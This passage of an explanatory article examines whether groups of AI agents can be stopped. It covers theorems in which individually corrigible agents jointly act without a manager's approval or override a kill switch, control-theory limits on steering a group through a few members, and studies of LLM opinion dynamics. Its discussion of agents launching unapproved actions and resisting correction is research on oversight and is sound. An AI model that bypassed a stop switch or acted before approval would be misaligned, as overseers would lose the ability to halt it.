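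Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 goes over the limit of 0.5. But an agent with a mean of 0.1 would need a bonus of more than 0.4 to exceed it, so agents well inside the limit can tolerate some interaction. Agrawal and colleagues also report that the failure is the norm across many ways of combining values, but leave most of the supporting plots to a later version.

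The result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the agents believed about each other. Dable-Heath and colleagues found a related pattern in a two-agent model. Their agent typically asks the human more often as it becomes less sure which game it is playing, but never asks a human it expects always to choose the worse option.

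### How far this fits present agents

The theorem shows that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody has shown that language models weigh a manager's likely mistakes in the way the theorem assumes. The theorem's two agents also choose at the same time and can't talk, whereas the agents in the July attack exchanged messages for days. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents agree to wait, though it might also let them mislead each other.

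The most important assumption in practice may be that an agent can override the kill switch. If the advertising software blocks any campaign the manager has not approved, an agent cannot launch one without approval. Such a restriction is easier to impose on advertising than on work in which agents need broad permissions.

Another approach is to make the agent value waiting more than anything it could gain from its task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference and keeping the off switch usable above the reward for the task, and claims provable guarantees for a single agent over many steps. An agent built this way would presumably ask even if its partner launched. But this approach might not help with the handovers, where every agent already defers. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which also focuses on the individual agent, gives a method for making a corrigible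 version of nearly any goal without reducing performance.

Such guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions, even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines an earlier result about agents that learn what a person wants by interacting with that person. The result assumes that they interact only once, that the person is rational, and that asking the person questions has no downside. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce agents that resist correction. Adding other agents is another change, and the one developers now make most often.

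### Steering a group through a few members

An overseer who can't reach every agent might still influence the group through a few of them. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and power grids, has an exact test of how much this can achieve. Let *x* be a list of numbers describing the members, such as how strongly each favours continuing a project. The standard linear model is

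$$x' = Ax + Bu$$

Here *x′* is the rate at which those numbers change, *A* records how strongly the members influence each other, *u* is the overseer's input, and *B* records which members receive it. With *n* members, the overseer can move the group from any state to any other exactly when

$$\mathrm{rank}\,[\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,] = n$$

This is the Kalman rank condition. *B* describes where the input arrives directly, *AB* where it arrives through one link, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the overseer can push the group. *Quiver Semistability and Structured Kalman Decompositions for Networked Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls this number the dimension of the controllable subspace.

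Suppose a hub influences two identical followers, and the overseer can reach only the hub:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

*AB* is then (0, 1, 1) and *A*<sup>2</sup>*B* is zero, so the rank is 2 rather than 3. The overseer can move the hub and can move the followers together, but can't change the difference between the followers by acting on the hub. This may be enough to push both followers below the level at which they stop work, but not to stop one and keep the other going if they start out alike.

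An extra input to either follower raises the rank to 3. *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025) estimates the number of members an overseer must reach as the larger of 1 and *N* − rank(*A*), where *N* is the number of members. In this example, *A* has rank 1, so the estimate is 2. An overseer must reach the most members in sparse networks with a few large hubs, and fewer in dense networks with evenly spread connections.

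Copies are especially hard to steer separately. Suppose each follower also drifts back towards zero. The rank stays at 2 if the followers drift at the same rate, but rises to 3 if their rates differ. One input is then enough, although a small difference in rates would require a very large input. An overseer who knows which links exist, but not their strengths, therefore needs to reach only one member in almost all cases, but two to be certain. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes these two numbers as lower and upper bounds, in a line of work that began with Lin's 1974 study of structural controllability.

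### Why language models don't fit the theory neatly

An orchestrator can read an instruction to stop the first coder and keep the second, and write each of them a different message. The hub in the example can't do this because it is limited to one number. In this respect, the theory underestimates what an overseer could achieve through one well-placed agent.

In other respects, the linear model overstates how well a group can be controlled. It allows inputs of any size, but a message can express only so strong a view. In the model, doubling an input doubles its effect, but a committed minority may have no lasting effect until one more member tips the whole group. Agents can also change *A* themselves by choosing whom to message. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) explains that the links in a network govern how fast its members reach agreement, so a language model that alters those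 links can help or harm the whole system. It adds that developers call language models at sparse and irregular times, whereas the equation describes continuous change.

*Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies of controlling networks mainly concerned people or physical sensors. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to the opinions of 30 agents that posted arguments about climate change, vaccines or gun control. They modelled each agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its starting opinion and a fixed opinion that all the agents shared. Including the fixed opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

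Their estimates show that neighbours may have little influence on an agent. The fitted weights imply that if an overseer held all of an agent's neighbours at one opinion on gun control indefinitely, a Gemma 3 agent would end up about 49% of the way from its own settled view to theirs, and a Llama 3.1 agent only about 1%. The prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance, which may have made them harder to persuade. These agents saw arguments, unlike the agents in the conformity experiments.

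Researchers disagree about which linear model of how agents' opinions change is right. In one such model, agents average their neighbours' views while holding on to their own starting opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that this model fits several AI model families surprisingly well, but Probine and colleagues found that starting opinions hardly mattered.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from symptoms. If agents only averaged their beliefs, a group could never become more confident of an answer than its most confident member was at the start, but groups running on Llama 3.1 often did. Adding a hidden belief for each agent to the averaging equation greatly improved predictions of new Llama runs but worsened predictions for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

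Developers could instead build agents that follow the theory. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and updates it with a linear rule. The language model still has to put beliefs into words and read them back, and each model distorts them in its own way. In groups whose members didn't hold on to their starting opinions, these distortions added up to a confident but wrong consensus.

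### Choosing whom to steer, or who sees whom

If an overseer can reach only one kind of agent, the strongest model is probably the best choice. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models in a naming game with meaningless labels and gave each model its own starting label. In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. When 12 agents running on a larger Claude model played with 12 on a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. Three models of similar size from different families had no clear leader, winning 39%, 36% and 25% of games. But a fault in the strongest model could spread just as easily as a correction.

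An overseer can also change *A*, by deciding who sees whose actions, without changing the agents themselves. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten identical agents in six games. More information helped or did no harm when agents served the group by doing well for themselves. It reduced the group's total payoff when agents could free-ride or crowd a shared venue, apparently because bad behaviour spread along the links that carried the information. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups did best when agents could not see each other's individual choices.

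When the number of links was fixed, their arrangement mattered mainly in the harmful games. The worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Splitting a group into teams may therefore fail to contain bad behaviour, since each team may settle into it. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, so other groups may respond differently.

These studies concern opinions, labels and simple games. They don't test whether an overseer can stop a group in the middle of real work by steering a few of its members.

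### Who may stop agents with different owners

When agents have different owners, there may be nobody with the authority to stop them all. The operator of a shared marketplace can cut off every agent in it, but those agents may continue elsewhere. If an agent obeyed anyone's order to stop, a competitor could easily sabotage it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes it as an unsolved problem to make agents defer to legitimate authority while refusing misuse, and suggests systems that detect conflicting instructions and pass them to a higher level. When the owners are separate companies, they have to agree on that higher level, or a government has to impose it.

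Suppose five companies agree on a shared stop order. Each recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, independently of the others. The table shows the effect of different rules.

| Companies needed to stop the group | Stops in a real emergency | Stops on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.001% |
| All five | 33% | almost never |

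Suppose five companies share control of a group of agents. Requiring three of them to approve a stop seems best, but getting three responses takes time. The companies could let any one of them pause the group for an hour and require three to keep it stopped. If all five rely on the same monitoring software, however, they may all miss the same emergency.

Owners may also fear that their rivals won't stop. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do.

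With these payoffs, a system does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one in three. A credible promise could therefore be enough, as could a joint order that binds both systems at the same moment. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with several overseers who have different interests than in their main model, which has only one overseer.

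### What developers test

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anderson reported in late August 2026 that the only group evaluations in system cards were some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and the simulated business competition Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic has published more elaborate group experiments separately, including the search for software flaws and the conflict over translating a program. Those experiments measure what groups achieve and how the agents in them treat each other, so they don't show whether people could stop a group.

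Developers could run a fairly simple test of stopping by giving a group a long task in a sealed environment, ordering it to stop halfway through, and measuring how much work was still going on an hour later. They would repeat the test stopping the agents one at a time, stopping them all at once, and with one agent missing the order. Afterwards they would give new agents a different task and the old shared files, and check whether they resumed the cancelled project. They would also run a single agent on the same task as a baseline.
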